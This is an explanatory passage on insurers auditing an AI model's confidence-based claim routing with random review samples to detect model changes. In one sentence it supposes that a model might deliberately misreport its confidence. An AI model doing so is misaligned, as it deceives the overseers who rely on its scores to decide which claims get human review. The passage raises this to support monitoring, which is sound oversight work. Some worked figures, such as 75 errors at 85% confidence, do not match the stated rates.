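The checks leave fewer places for reviewing claims that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the insurer, with its original 1,500 places, uses 300 of them for random claims at 95% confidence instead of claims at 85%. Reviewers would find about 15 errors in those places instead of 75, so 60 more errors would get through each week. But the insurer could detect a change in the model. If a new version doubled the error rate at 95%, the sample would contain about 30 errors instead of 15, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the change went unnoticed, nearly 290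 extra errors would get through every week.

Random checks matter even more if a model might misreport its confidence deliberately, since a threshold on its own statements would offer little protection.

A rule that uses a confidence score should specify the model version and the exact request that produces the score. It should also state whether a case exactly at the threshold passes, how the system breaks ties, and the error rate the operator measured among cases that pass.
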